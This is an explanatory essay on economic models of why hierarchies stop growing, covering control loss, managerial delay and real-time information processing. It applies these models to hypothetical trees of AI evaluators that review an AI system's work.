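# Limits to hierarchy size that do not depend on loss of control

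## Why hierarchies might stop growing

A hierarchy is a tree of people or programs in which each member reports to one superior. Firms, armies and ministries are hierarchies of people. Engineers can also arrange AI programs in a hierarchy, for example to check the work of other AI programs. For about a century, economists have asked why hierarchical organisations do not grow without limit. The same question applies to AI programs. If a hundred checkers do better than ten, is there a number beyond which adding more stops helping?

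The best-known explanation for why hierarchies might stop growing is loss of control. Members slack a little or shade their reports, and the damage accumulates from level to level until those at the top no longer direct those at the bottom. Other explanations would hold even if everyone were honest and diligent, because combining reports takes time, attention is limited, experts are scarce, and somebody has to coordinate specialised work. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, make the same distinction. Organisations may miss their goals because their members want different things, or because communicating and thinking take time and energy even when all members want the same thing. Economists have studied the first problem much more than the second.

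The span of control, s, is the number of direct subordinates each superior has, or the number of reports each superior reads. H is the number of levels above the base, and n is the number of units at the base. If every superior has the same span, n = s^H. For example, with a span of 10 and three levels above the base, 111 superiors oversee 1,000 units at the base.

### The replication puzzle

Suppose a firm makes q units a week. It pays 100 for premises, 10 per unit for labour and materials, and q²/100 for management, so each unit costs 100/q + 10 + q/100. The unit cost is 12.50 at 50 units a week, 12.00 at 100, 12.50 at 200 and 14.25 at 400. Returns to scale describe how cost or loss per unit changes as an organisation grows. Here they are increasing up to 100 units a week, because the unit cost is falling, and decreasing after that. The firm's optimal size is therefore 100 units a week,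 where the unit cost is lowest. If the unit cost kept falling as the firm grew, there would be no optimal size.

A firm that wants to make 200 units seems to have no reason to pay 12.50, since it could run two copies of the 100-unit firm side by side and pay 12.00. It could keep growing by adding more copies. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) describes the classical conclusion that returns should decrease only when some input stays fixed, because a large firm can always imitate several small ones and may also find ways of organising that small firms cannot. The paper calls this conclusion troubling, since most industries contain several firms rather than one giant firm.

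Williamson (2009), in *The limits of firms*, an extract from a 1985 book, asks what stops one big firm from matching whatever a group of small firms achieves and then improving on it. He thought nobody had yet given an adequate answer. A specialised supplier produces cheaply because it serves many customers, and he argued that a customer who bought the supplier could keep this advantage by telling it to go on serving the whole market. The limit must therefore come from the cost of running things inside a firm. In the invented example, this cost is the management term, q²/100, and the puzzle is why it quadruples when the firm doubles in size.

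Coase's theory in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) depends on such a rising cost. It holds that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm. He suggested that as a firm grew, the entrepreneur's work might yield decreasing returns and the entrepreneur might make more mistakes in allocating resources. Both problems would be worse where the firm's activities were scattered, dissimilar, or exposed to changing prices. Coase cited two 1934 articles, by Nicholas Kaldor and Austin Robinson, for a fuller treatment.

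Kaldor argued that a firm can hire more of everything except coordination. To coordinate, someone must weigh each decision against all the others that the firm has made or is likely to make, so each decision must, in the words that Van Zandt and Radner quote, "pass through a single brain". If this means comparing every pair of decisions, 100 decisions make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900, about four times as many. Two separate firms with 100 decisions each would have only 9,900 pairs in total, because neither would weigh its decisions against the other's. A large firm built from copies of a small one therefore avoids the extra comparisons only if nobody at headquarters tries to coordinate the copies. Kaldor added that coordination is a task only where circumstances change. If they stayed the same, managers could settle the plan once.

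Robinson stressed managerial delay, because a large organisation may be slow to decide. He was writing against the popular movement for the "rationalisation" of British industry. *Theories of the firm in England before Coase* (Cristiano, 2015) recounts how its campaigners pressed for mergers in the 1920s on the ground that bigger firms were more efficient, and how a number of economists resisted. Robinson thought that management limited the efficient size of a firm, although he saw no upper limit to technical efficiency. Philip Sargant Florence, another Cambridge-trained economist, disagreed, and the two quarrelled over it in the *Economic Journal* in 1934. Florence treated the managing unit as an organisation, not an individual, and saw no limit to the gains from scale once a firm had time to reorganise. This is a serious objection to the idea of a single managing brain, since large firms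 divide the work of managing among many people. Much of the later theory incorporates Florence's point and deals with the losses caused by dividing that work.

### Loss of control

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed the limit to losses that accumulate across levels, rather than to one overworked person at the top. Each manager can oversee only s subordinates, so a growing firm has to add levels, and at each level only a fraction a of what the superior intends is carried out. As Mookherjee (2009) writes out the model in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a firm with H levels above the base has s^H workers but an output of only (a·s)^H.

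Take a span of 5 and let nine tenths of intentions survive each level. Everyone, including the owner, earns a wage of 1, and a worker under full control would bring in 2. (Williamson let wages rise with rank; equal wages keep the sums short.)

| Levels above the base | Workers | Wage bill | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 | 182.3 | 26.3 |
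| 4 | 625 | 781 | 820.1 | 39.1 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 | 3,690.6 | −215.4 |

The wage bill levels off at about 1.25 per worker, while revenue per worker shrinks by a tenth with every level. Profit is highest with four levels, and a firm with five loses money. This result is very sensitive to the fraction that survives each level. If that fraction rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the best firm has eight levels and about 390,000 workers, and if nothing is lost between levels, the firm has no optimal size. The limit on size therefore depends on what causes the loss between levels, which the model does not explain.

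Williamson motivated the idea of control loss with psychological experiments on "serial reproduction", in which a message loses content as it passes through a chain of people, although each of them believes they have passed on everything important. Other economists have used "control loss" for slacking and misreporting by people with their own ends. The two problems call for different remedies, so this report separates them. From here on, control loss means a gap between what the top wants and what the bottom does that grows with the number of levels because members slack, misreport or pursue their own ends. An honest error is a mistake or omission by a member who is trying to do the job well, including a garbled message.

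*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) describes a case in which control loss, in this narrower meaning, does not limit size. In the model, a supervisor divides the working week equally among subordinates. Each subordinate runs some risk that the supervisor will learn how much he really worked, in which case he loses pay for the idle time. The more subordinates there are, the smaller this risk is and the less they work. An owner who supervises everyone in person therefore cannot expand the firm forever.

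Now suppose the owner hires supervisors and checks on them in the same way. Say the best firm without supervisors has 20 workers, who each get a twentieth of the owner's attention and work nine tenths of the week. A supervisor facing the same risk will also work nine tenths of the week. If that supervisor has 18 subordinates instead of 20, each still gets a twentieth of a full week's attention (0.9 divided by 18) and behaves exactly as the original 20 did. The owner can keep adding levels in this way at the same wages. Everybody slacks a little, but the slack does not compound, so workers at the bottom put in nine tenths of a week however many levels are above them. As long as the small firm earned more than the owner could have made working alone, each new level adds to profit, and profit grows without bound.

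This method depends on employees not knowing when the supervisor is watching. If they know, they work only while watched, so nine tenths of a week's work takes nine tenths of a week's watching. The supervisor must be watched just as much, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week to give. The firm therefore has a maximum size. Calvo and Wellisz concluded that whether loss of control limits the firm "depends crucially on the nature of the supervision process", and Mookherjee notes that even some scope for unannounced checks is enough to remove the limit.

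Slacking can still limit a hierarchy under some assumptions. The model assumes that supervisors report honestly, and Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which collusion between supervisors and workers limits the firm's size. He also describes a 1994 model by Qian that restores the limit by letting each manager's shortfall reduce the firm's revenue directly, but he objects that Qian gives no reason why a manager's effort should matter beyond its effect on the people below. The 1978 result does establish that a hierarchy of imperfectly diligent people need not have a largest size, and that spot checks, a fairly ordinary practice, can be enough to remove the limit. The claim that organisations generally have a largest sensible size therefore needs some further reason, and the obvious place to look is the burdens that fall on honest members.

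### Limits on span, depth and total size

People often conflate limits on different quantities when they argue about "the" limit on a hierarchy. A limit on span caps the number of subordinates or reports that one superior can handle, but it does not by itself cap the size of the organisation, which can add levels. With a span of 10, three levels above the base cover 1,000 units and six cover a million. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, supervisors' time restricts the span but nothing restricts the depth, so the firm grows indefinitely.

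A limit on the number of levels also does not cap total size if superiors can take on more subordinates, since three levels with a span of 100 cover a million units. Williamson's firm stops growing because it has both a fixed span and a loss at every added level.

Total size can also have its own limit, whatever the shape of the hierarchy. Kaldor's comparisons multiply with the number of decisions, and rearranging the managers does not reduce the number of pairs to compare. Few of these limits are absolute. A wider span or one more level is usually still possible, but it costs more than it brings in.

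### Perfect monitoring and the evaluator tree

One way to separate control loss from other limits on hierarchy size is to assume perfect monitoring, in which someone observes every member's conduct at no cost, so nobody gains by slacking or misreporting. This assumption leaves open whether the observer understands everything they see. Robinson's delay would remain, because even a diligent manager needs time to read reports. Kaldor's comparisons would also remain, as would honest errors if the people making them were unaware of them.

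The supposition is far-fetched for an office full of people. It is somewhat less far-fetched for AI programs, because their operators can record everything the programs read and write, although a complete record of a program's output does not establish what the program was aiming at. Evaluator trees are therefore a natural test case. An evaluator tree is a hierarchy of AI evaluators in which the lowest check small pieces of work and each higher one judges from the reports below it. The root evaluator, at the top, is an AI model or a human being, and people act on its verdict.

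Suppose an AI system has spent several days rewriting a company's software and has left a log of 500,000 lines, far more than anyone wants to read. The company cuts the log into 1,000 pieces of 500 lines. A thousand evaluators each read one piece, look for signs of error or misconduct, and write a short report. Above them, 100 evaluators each read ten of these reports and write their own, and ten more evaluators do the same with those 100 reports. The root evaluator reads the last ten reports and decides whether the company should accept the work, without having read any of the log. In the notation above, n is 1,000, s is 10 and H is 3.

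The idea comes from recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A system trained on a simpler task helps a person judge how well the next system does a harder one. The researchers compared the scheme to a company in which each manager, up to the chief executive, has to evaluate only his or her direct reports. They thought such a company could take on problems that no person could solve or even evaluate alone, provided that every employee was very competent. They left open whether small mistakes at one stage would lead to larger ones at the next.

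## The time needed to combine many reports

Perfect monitoring would not remove the managerial delay that Robinson described, but hiring more people to read the reports might reduce it. Van Zandt and Radner point out that one person, given enough time, can do almost any information-processing task that a group can do. The group's advantage is that it finishes sooner. How much time it saves depends on how far its members can divide the work and how long they take to combine the results.

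In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) calculated the time needed to combine reports by treating managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by the number of managers it needs and by its aggregation delay, the time from when data arrive at the base to when their combined result is available at the top. His simplest case is batch processing, in which managers combine one fixed set of data that is all available at the start.

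### Adding up four reports

Each manager in the model has an in-box and keeps one running total. In each cycle, a manager can add one number from the in-box to the total. Sending the total to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague has to spend a cycle reading it, as with any other number. Everyone knows what to do and nobody makes mistakes.

The arithmetic represents slower work, such as reading a long report on one market and deciding what it implies for the whole company. The same reasoning applies to any task in which how the items are grouped does not affect the answer. For example, to find the best of 100 projects, two people can each pick the best of 50 and then compare their choices.

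Van Zandt and Radner illustrate the rules with a firm that has four sales offices. One manager who receives all four sales figures needs four cycles to add them up. Two managers working in parallel need only three. Each reads two figures in the first two cycles, and in the third, one reads the other's subtotal and adds it to their own. This saves a cycle but increases the total reading from four numbers to five, because one manager also has to read a subtotal.

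No number of managers could finish in two cycles. A manager can read only one figure in the first cycle, so every running total covers at most one office when that cycle ends. In the second cycle, a manager can add either another raw figure or a colleague's total, each covering at most one office. After two cycles, therefore, no total can cover more than two of the four offices.

### The shortest possible delay

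The same argument works for any number of items. The most a manager can do in one cycle is add the total of a colleague who has covered just as many items, which doubles the coverage. The largest number of items that one total can cover is therefore 1 after one cycle, 2 after two, 4 after three and 2^(t−1) after t cycles. Combining n items requires 2^(t−1) to be at least n, so

minimum delay = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 cycles,

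where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 1,024 items the minimum is 11 cycles, and for a million it is 21.

Computer scientists have a similar result for processors that share a memory. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt 1994) describes processors that can each take in two numbers at once, and gives the minimum time to combine n numbers as ⌈log₂ n⌉ cycles. Radner's managers need one more cycle because they have to read their first number separately.

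This delay comes from having to produce a single combined answer rather than from the amount of data. Van Zandt and Radner give the example of adding two lists of n numbers entry by entry. With n managers, one for each pair of entries, the job takes the same time whether the lists have ten entries or ten million. The delay grows with n only if the managers must add all the entries into one total.

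The minimum time grows slowly with the number of items, though, and a moderate number of managers achieves most of the possible saving. One person would need 1,024 cycles to add 1,024 items. If 64 managers read 16 items each and then combine their totals in pairs, they need 16 cycles for the items and six for the pairing, or 22 in all. Cutting this to the minimum of 11 cycles takes another 448 managers, so that 512 managers read two items each and combine their totals in nine rounds of pairing.

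A firm can also spend money on making one office faster instead of hiring more people. Cukrowski (1995), in *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm*, assumed a fixed budget for staff and equipment and asked when it is worth dividing between two offices. Suppose the budget pays for either one office that handles 10 items a minute or two that handle 6 each. The single office adds 100 items in 10 minutes. The two offices take 8 minutes 20 seconds to add 50 items each, and one needs another 10 seconds to read the other's total, so they finish in 8 minutes 30 seconds. If half the budget bought exactly half the speed, the two offices would need 10 minutes 12 seconds, and the single office would be faster. Dividing the work therefore saves time only when concentrating resources in one office yields diminishing returns.

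### Skip-level reporting

The arrangements that use managers' time best in Radner's model do not look like ordinary organisation charts. Cukrowski (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, draws such an arrangement for 40 items and eight managers. All eight, including the one at the top, begin by reading five items each. In the sixth cycle, four of them each read the total of one of the other four. In the seventh, two of those four each read the total of one of the other two, and in the eighth the top manager reads the last remaining total.

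The top manager has three direct subordinates, all of different ranks. One has read only raw items, one has a single subordinate, and one has two direct subordinates. This is skip-level reporting, in which some people report to a superior several ranks above them. A conventional office would have eight clerks read five items each and a ninth person read the clerks' eight totals. That takes 13 cycles instead of eight and needs an extra person, who is idle for the first five cycles and then becomes a bottleneck. Garicano and Prat explain that the efficient arrangement gives senior people raw data to read when they would otherwise be waiting for reports.

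Radner measured the cost of managers by counting them. In the 40-item example, half of the eight managers finish after five cycles and could then do other work, so paying all eight for eight cycles would mean paying for 64 cycles when the job involves only 47 readings. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998), in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*, argued that the right measure is the time managers are busy. They showed that Radner's sufficient conditions for efficiency hold on either measure, and they strengthened his finding that efficient hierarchies are irregular.

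One objection is that few real organisations look like this. According to Cukrowski, Radner himself noted that AT&T had skip-level reporting, and used that name for it, but that the practice did not seem widespread.

One possible explanation is that most organisations process data repeatedly rather than in a single batch. Garicano and Prat describe a 1994 model by Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont in which new sets of data keep arriving and the aim is to process as many as possible. With four items again, two managers could read two each while a third reads their totals. This conventional hierarchy needs four cycles and six readings, so it is slower and takes more work than two managers working in parallel. But none of its managers is busy for more than two cycles per set, so it can start a new set every two cycles, compared with every three for the parallel pair and every four for a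 single reader. Repetition does not always favour conventional hierarchies, however. Van Zandt reports that the efficient networks he worked out for data arriving at regular intervals were not even hierarchies.

Cukrowski offers a different explanation, that people make mistakes and may disagree about what they are looking for. He found that when a team is choosing the best project, skip-level reporting is generally efficient only if errors do not matter, the projects are all identical, or everyone judges by the same standard. Otherwise the best arrangement balances delay against error and varies by decision. He attributes some of the disagreement to private interests, which perfect monitoring would deal with, and some to misunderstanding the purpose of the analysis, which can happen even when people are honest.

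### Trading delay against wages

Michael Keren and David Levhari had already studied delay in more conventional hierarchies, where everyone on the same level has the same span. In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), they looked for the hierarchy that would oversee a fixed number of productive units at the lowest total cost, counting both wages and the cost of slow decisions.

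Scholars differ over what the managers in this model do. Van Zandt interprets the model as Radner's adding-up problem with the extra requirement that the hierarchy be balanced. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, classes it as a "production hierarchy", in which managers organise the work of those below them and no reports travel upwards. In both versions delays accumulate from level to level, so if dealing with each subordinate takes one unit of time and each level has to wait for the one before it, the total delay is the sum of the spans.

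Keren and Levhari's main result is that spans should widen towards the base. A hierarchy over 1,000 units shows why:

| Spans, from top to base | Delay | Superiors |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 111 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 35 | 56 |
| 20, 10, 5 | 35 | 221 |

Most superiors are on the lowest managerial level, so wider spans save the most wages there. Compared with equal spans, widening or narrowing the spans towards the base adds five units of delay, but widening halves the number of superiors while narrowing doubles it. Because widening removes 55 superiors, equal spans are cheaper than widening ones only if a unit of delay costs more than 11 wages. When only time matters, the best spans are equal at every level.

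Keren and Levhari thought this matched what researchers had observed. Spans in businesses tend to widen towards the base, while armies, where wages are a secondary concern, have more uniform spans. Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, adds evidence from American and Canadian oil refineries, where superintendents had fewer direct subordinates than general foremen, who had fewer than foremen. These patterns are consistent with the theory but hardly establish it, since senior managers might have narrow spans because their subordinates' work is harder to coordinate.

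Another prediction of Keren and Levhari's model fits the evidence less well. In the model, hierarchies become taller and narrower as delay becomes more expensive, because smaller spans mean less waiting at each level. Patacconi cites research by Rajan and Wulf showing that large American companies did the reverse over about two decades, removing layers and having more managers report directly to the top. General Electric's chief executive gave faster decisions as a reason for cutting a layer in 2002. Patacconi reproduces the flattening by adding gains from specialisation to the model, which suggests that the time spent combining reports is only part of what makes tall organisations slow.

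Keren and Levhari treated spans and levels as quantities that can take fractional values. Patacconi notes that Van Zandt later showed this approximation to be inaccurate, particularly for the number of levels. Keren and Levhari's result about spans still holds, because Patacconi obtains it as a special case without the approximation.

### A million items

To see how much the span matters on a larger scale, suppose a balanced tree combines a million items and everyone in it reads one report per unit of time. With H levels and a span of s, the delay is s × H. The total reading is the number of items plus the number of reports that superiors write for other superiors.

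| Span | Levels | Delay | Total reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 | about 2.00 million |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | about 1.33 million |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | about 1.11 million |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | about 1.01 million |
| One reader | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 million |

If reading a report takes a minute, a tree with a span of 10 finishes in an hour, while a single reader working day and night would need almost two years. The tree requires only 11% more reading than the single reader does. Very narrow spans are wasteful. A span of 2 is no faster than a span of 4, because it halves the time at each level but doubles the number of levels. It also requires 50% more reading. A span of 3 needs 13 levels and takes 39 units, which is about as fast as a tree with equal spans can be.

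Requiring the hierarchy to be balanced adds a lot of delay here. The tree with a span of 10 has 111,111 superiors and takes 60 units of time. With skip-level reporting, each superior could read nine items, leaving one item over, and they could then combine everything in 17 rounds of pairing. They would finish in 26 units, with the same staff and the same total reading. Radner's minimum for a million items is 21 units, so this is close to the fastest possible. An organisation that finds its hierarchy too slow may therefore save more time by changing who reports to whom than by hiring.

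Delay also grows very slowly with size. At a span of 10, a thousand items take 30 units of time, a million take 60 and a billion take 90, so each tenfold increase in size adds ten units. The delay has no upper limit, but it doesn't suddenly become unmanageable at a particular size.

### When delay makes a firm too large

In *The Internal Organization of the Firm and the Shape of Average Costs*, Keren and Levhari (1983) examined whether this slow increase is enough to limit a firm's size. In their model, output falls as coordination takes longer, but production may become more efficient with size. They derived conditions under which average cost eventually rises despite any such gain, and concluded that the presumption of a limit on firm size holds "under reasonable, though not all, conditions".

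A hypothetical firm with a span of 10 grows tenfold by adding a level. The ratio of superiors to workers stays close to one to nine, so the wages of the extra managers do not make the larger firm more expensive per worker. Suppose that with each added level, better production methods raise output per worker by 5%, while ten more units of delay lower it by 8%. Output per worker then falls by about 3%, and average cost rises with every level. If the delay lowered output by only 3%, average cost would keep falling and the firm would have no optimal size.

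The percentages need not stay constant as the firm grows. If the gains in production eventually run out while each new level continues to reduce output by a similar proportion, average cost must rise. If slow decisions cannot push output below some floor, and production keeps improving, average cost need not rise. The delay is the same length in all these cases, so whether there is a limit depends on how much the delay reduces output.

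Neither Radner's model nor Keren and Levhari's explains the loss from delay. Van Zandt notes that in models of this kind the economist has to assume that loss, because the models treat the calculation separately from the decision it is for. A tree with a span of 10 takes 30 units longer to add up a billion items than a million, but how much those 30 units matter depends on what the items describe. Totals from an old census will be just as accurate when they reach the top, whereas a total of this morning's orders may already be a poor guide to what customers want.

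## Information that goes out of date on the way up

In real-time processing, an organisation makes repeated decisions while new data keep arriving and old data lose value. The evaluators that checked the log of a finished software project were doing batch processing. If the AI system were still working and the root evaluator had to decide every hour whether to stop it, the same tree would be doing real-time processing.

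Van Zandt and Radner built a model of real-time processing to find out when delay limits an organisation's size. A firm has n sales offices, and demand at each office changes from day to day. The firm sets its total output centrally, so every day it has to predict total demand from past sales figures. It incurs a loss whenever output differs from demand. As in Radner's model, each manager reads one sales figure or one colleague's subtotal per cycle. The loss from delay follows from how quickly demand changes, so the economist does not have to assume it.

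### Fresh figures or a colleague's report

Suppose the firm has four offices and a manager can read one figure a day. The firm needs a new prediction every day, so several managers or pairs of managers work at once, each on a different day's prediction. Van Zandt and Radner compare four ways of doing this:

| Who prepares each prediction | Which figures they read | Age of the four figures, in days | Managers needed |
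|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | All from the same day | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Two managers | All from the same day | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 |
| One manager | The latest available | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 |
| Two managers | The latest available | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5 |

Working in pairs has no clear advantage over working alone if managers always read the latest figure. On the last day before the prediction is due, one member of the pair is reading the other's subtotal, while a manager working alone would be reading yesterday's sales. If managers read only figures from the same day, working in pairs makes every figure a day newer, just as it saves time in batch processing. But a manager who reaches the last office on the fourth day has no reason to read that office's figure from the first day.

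In real-time processing, a manager who listens to a subordinate gives up the chance to read something newer, a tradeoff that does not exist in batch processing. Van Zandt and Radner compare this to a manager who would rather read today's newspaper than hear a subordinate's summary of the last five days' news. Real-time processing also has no single measure of delay, as Van Zandt (1999) points out in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations*.

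Whether listening is worthwhile depends on how fast the figures go out of date. Let γ be the persistence of demand, the fraction of an office's departure from its usual sales that carries over to the next day on average. The rest of each day's change is unpredictable. If the firm's loss is the square of its error, using a figure d days old removes a share γ^(2d) of the expected loss from that office. If γ is 0.9, yesterday's figure removes 81% of the expected loss and a two-day-old figure removes 66%.

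The first theorem in the 1996 draft concerns offices whose demand varies independently. It shows that if the persistence of demand is √½ (about 0.707) or less, one manager should compute each prediction alone, however many offices there are and even if managers cost nothing.

If persistence is exactly √½, a figure loses half its value each day. A manager can read either a new sales figure, worth 1, or a subordinate's report. The subordinate read one figure a day, so the newest figure in the report is a day older than the new one and is worth ½, the next is worth ¼, the next ⅛, and so on. These values add up to less than 1 however many figures the report covers, so the manager should read the new figure. This rules out the first report that anyone might send, and therefore all later ones.

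At higher persistence, reports become worth reading. With a persistence of 0.9, a long report can be worth up to about 4.3 new figures. One manager is still better than two for four offices, but two are better for six, because they remove 3.24 offices' worth of expected loss, compared with 3.06 for one. The best number of managers per prediction grows without limit as the number of offices grows.

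The theorem assumes that managers read one figure per period, so persistence here is measured over the time it takes to read one figure. In the same market, a manager who reads faster faces higher persistence and has more reason to listen to colleagues. Staff can also build on the previous day's work. In another of Van Zandt and Radner's examples, one manager keeps a running prediction and corrects it daily with a subtotal from one of four colleagues. Each prediction then draws on an unlimited amount of old data but still only a limited amount of recent data.

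### When a larger firm predicts worse

A firm might stop growing because of how its errors add up, whether or not its managers are slow. To separate this cause from the effect of slow managers, Van Zandt and Radner solve each problem twice. With unlimited computation, the firm may have to pay for data but can process any amount of it instantly. With limited computation, data are free but managers take time to combine them. By the doubling argument from batch processing, a prediction can then use only one figure that is a day old, two that are at most two days old, and 2^(d−1) that are at most d days old. In a later version of the paper, they call this kind of limit the "iron law of delay".

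When demand at different offices tends to move together and the loss is the square of the firm's total error, the firm's size is limited even with unlimited computation and no delay. If ten offices each sell one unit more than predicted, the total error is 10 and the loss is 100, or 10 per office. If a hundred offices do, the total error is 100 and the loss is 10,000, or 100 per office.

If demand at each office is unrelated to demand at the others, errors partly cancel, and with unlimited computation the loss per office is the same at every size. With limited computation, returns eventually decrease as the firm grows. If figures more than ten days old are useless, for example, a prediction can use at most 512 newer ones, so a firm with 512,000 offices has useful information about at most one office in a thousand. As the firm grows, its loss per office approaches that of a firm that uses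 no data.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 offices each have a persistence of √½ and would each cause an expected loss of 1 if nobody read any figures. As 100 separate firms, each could read its own figure from the day before and halve its loss, bringing the total down to 50. If they merged, one manager would prepare each prediction and would reduce the total loss by ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which adds up to less than 1, so the merged firm's loss would still be above 99.

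Merging unrelated offices has no advantages here even when computation is unlimited, so this case does not show that delay outweighs the advantages of size. To study cases in which a larger firm should do better, Van Zandt and Radner use a loss that depends on the error per office. This is reasonable if, for example, a larger firm has proportionally more storage for unsold goods.

Suppose first that all offices follow a shared trend and differ only by random noise that does not carry over from day to day. Returns then always increase, even with limited computation. A large firm can use a small firm's prediction procedure, reading the same number of figures, and scale the answer up to its own size. The prediction is just as fresh, and the firm spreads the cost of making it over more offices. The firm doesn't need to read a figure from every office. With a batch model that requires this, one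 would wrongly conclude that delay limits the firm's size.

The outcome can be different if each office also has persistent changes of its own. In Van Zandt and Radner's example, both the shared trend and the local part of demand are close to random walks, in which each day's level is the previous day's plus an unpredictable change. The daily change has a variance of 2 in the trend and 1 in the local part. The loss is the square of the error per office, and managers cost almost nothing. Their formulas give these losses:

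| Offices in the firm | Loss per office, unlimited computation | Loss per office, limited computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | at least 3.04 |
| 4 | 2.25 | at least 3.13 |
| 100 | 2.01 | at least 3.14 |

A firm with one office can predict that today's sales will equal yesterday's, so it doesn't matter that it can't tell how much of yesterday's figure came from the trend and how much was local. A large firm mainly needs to predict the trend, because local changes mostly cancel out across its offices. If computation were unlimited, it could identify the trend almost exactly by averaging yesterday's figures from all its offices. With limited computation, it can use only one figure from yesterday and one from the day before, each mixed with local changes. The values in the last column are minimums because they are calculated as if the firm knew everything that happened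 three or more days ago.

In this example, the best size is a single office, although with unlimited computation the firm should grow indefinitely. Merging raises the loss only slightly, by 1% for two offices, but limited computation also removes a possible gain of up to a third. Van Zandt and Radner chose the numbers to produce this result. Small changes to the numbers would not reverse it, but the example does not show how common such cases are.

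### Why copying a small firm fails

These results help with the replication puzzle. Suppose a firm with 800 offices has eight divisions of 100, each making its prediction exactly as an independent firm of that size would. With unlimited computation, headquarters could add the eight predictions without delay. The divisions' errors would partly offset each other, so the large firm would have a lower loss per office, as described above, than the small ones.

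With limited computation, the firm still has to combine the eight predictions its divisions produce. Even if it combines them in pairs, this takes three more cycles, so every division has to finish three cycles earlier and use older data than an independent firm would. A large firm avoids this delay if it copies one small firm, as it does when all offices follow a shared trend, but not if it copies several and merges their results.

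The problem also arises when firms choose projects, not just when they add up sales. Van Zandt and Radner describe n firms that each choose the better of two projects. If each firm has one administrator who compares one pair per period, all n firms finish in a single period. If the firms merge and choose the best n of all 2n projects, the selection takes more than log₂ n periods, because the choices now depend on each other.

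The merged firm could avoid the delay by letting each division decide for itself, but Van Zandt and Radner argue that the divisions would then in effect be separate firms, just as companies with the same shareholders are separate companies. In their example, two farmers buy a large tractor together. If they only share the tractor, they still have two farms, but if they decide together how to cultivate all the land, they have created a new enterprise and must pool what they know about soils and markets.

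This reply depends on equating a firm with a single central decision, but real firms centralise some decisions and delegate others. Van Zandt and Radner acknowledge that their model may understate the size of firms because it ignores delegation. They add that it may also overstate their size because it leaves out coordination between separate firms through markets and contracts.

### The value of a head office

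Van Zandt's later paper, *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, models organisations that delegate. It distinguishes dividing the work of processing information from dividing the decisions themselves, and shows that delay can make it worthwhile to divide decisions even when communication costs nothing.

*Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) uses a simplified version of this model to study size. The n shops at the base need some resource, such as money, in amounts that keep changing. Information about their needs flows up through H levels of offices. The root office at the top divides the budget among its direct subordinates, each of which divides its share among its own, and so on down to the shops. Lower offices cover fewer shops and so can use more recent information. The root handles only the division between the largest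 groups.

The root is worth keeping if its decisions add more value than they cost. Its net value is

σ²(s − 1)b^L − ws.

- σ² measures how much the shops' needs vary, and therefore how much the organisation can gain by moving resources between them.
- s is the root's span, the number of its direct subordinates. The formula uses s − 1 because an office with one subordinate has nothing to divide.
- b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well information keeps. Each unit of delay multiplies the value of a decision by b, so a low b means a fast-changing environment.
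- L is the total delay behind the root's decisions. It equals αH + ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. The term ln n is the time needed to combine information about n shops, and α is a fixed delay at each level for other work, such as passing budgets down.
- w is the wage cost of dealing with one subordinate, so the root costs ws.

If the organisation could process information instantly and at no cost, the gain per shop would be σ²(n − 1)/n. This rises with n, so the organisation in this model does have a reason to grow.

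Delay limits the size of a hierarchy with a fixed number of levels, even if managers cost nothing. If a single office directs all the shops, the value per shop is greatest at 1 − 1/ln b shops, which is about 2 when b is 0.5, between 5 and 6 when b is 0.8, and about 20 when b is 0.95. Adding a level of delegation raises the value per shop, but that value still eventually falls as the organisation grows.

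With free managers (w = 0) and no limit on levels, however, there is no bound on size. If several identical hierarchies are merged under a new root, the existing offices still divide resources among their own subordinates as well as before. The new root's net value is σ²(s − 1)b^L, which is positive for any L. Merging therefore always adds value, even if the new root's information is long out of date.

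This conclusion depends on the root giving old information no more weight than it deserves, so that a root with very old information achieves little but does no harm. A head office that trusted stale figures too much could make worse decisions than its subordinates would have made alone. Its value would then be negative, and merging would no longer be guaranteed to help, even if managers cost nothing.

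Any positive wage limits the size. For the root to be worth its cost, σ²(s − 1)b^L must be at least ws. Since s − 1 is less than s, this requires σ²b^L to be greater than w, or

b^L > W, where W = w/σ².

W is the wage relative to the variation in the shops' needs. The delay L is at least ln n, so b^(ln n) must also be greater than W. Taking logarithms gives ln n × ln b > ln W. Because ln b is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so

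n < W^(1/ln b).

If W is 0.01, the bound is about 768 shops when b is 0.5 and about 900 million when b is 0.8. A wage ten times lower would multiply the bound by about 28 when b is 0.5 and by about 30,000 when b is 0.8. The bound always exists if managers cost anything, but in a slow-changing environment it may be far larger than any organisation anyone would build.

It is also only an upper bound, since the derivation drops the fixed delay at each level and treats s − 1 as if it were s. The best size can be much smaller. Suppose that σ² is 100 and w is 1, so that W is again 0.01, that every office has ten subordinates, and that α is 1. The root then always costs 10, and its decisions have these values:

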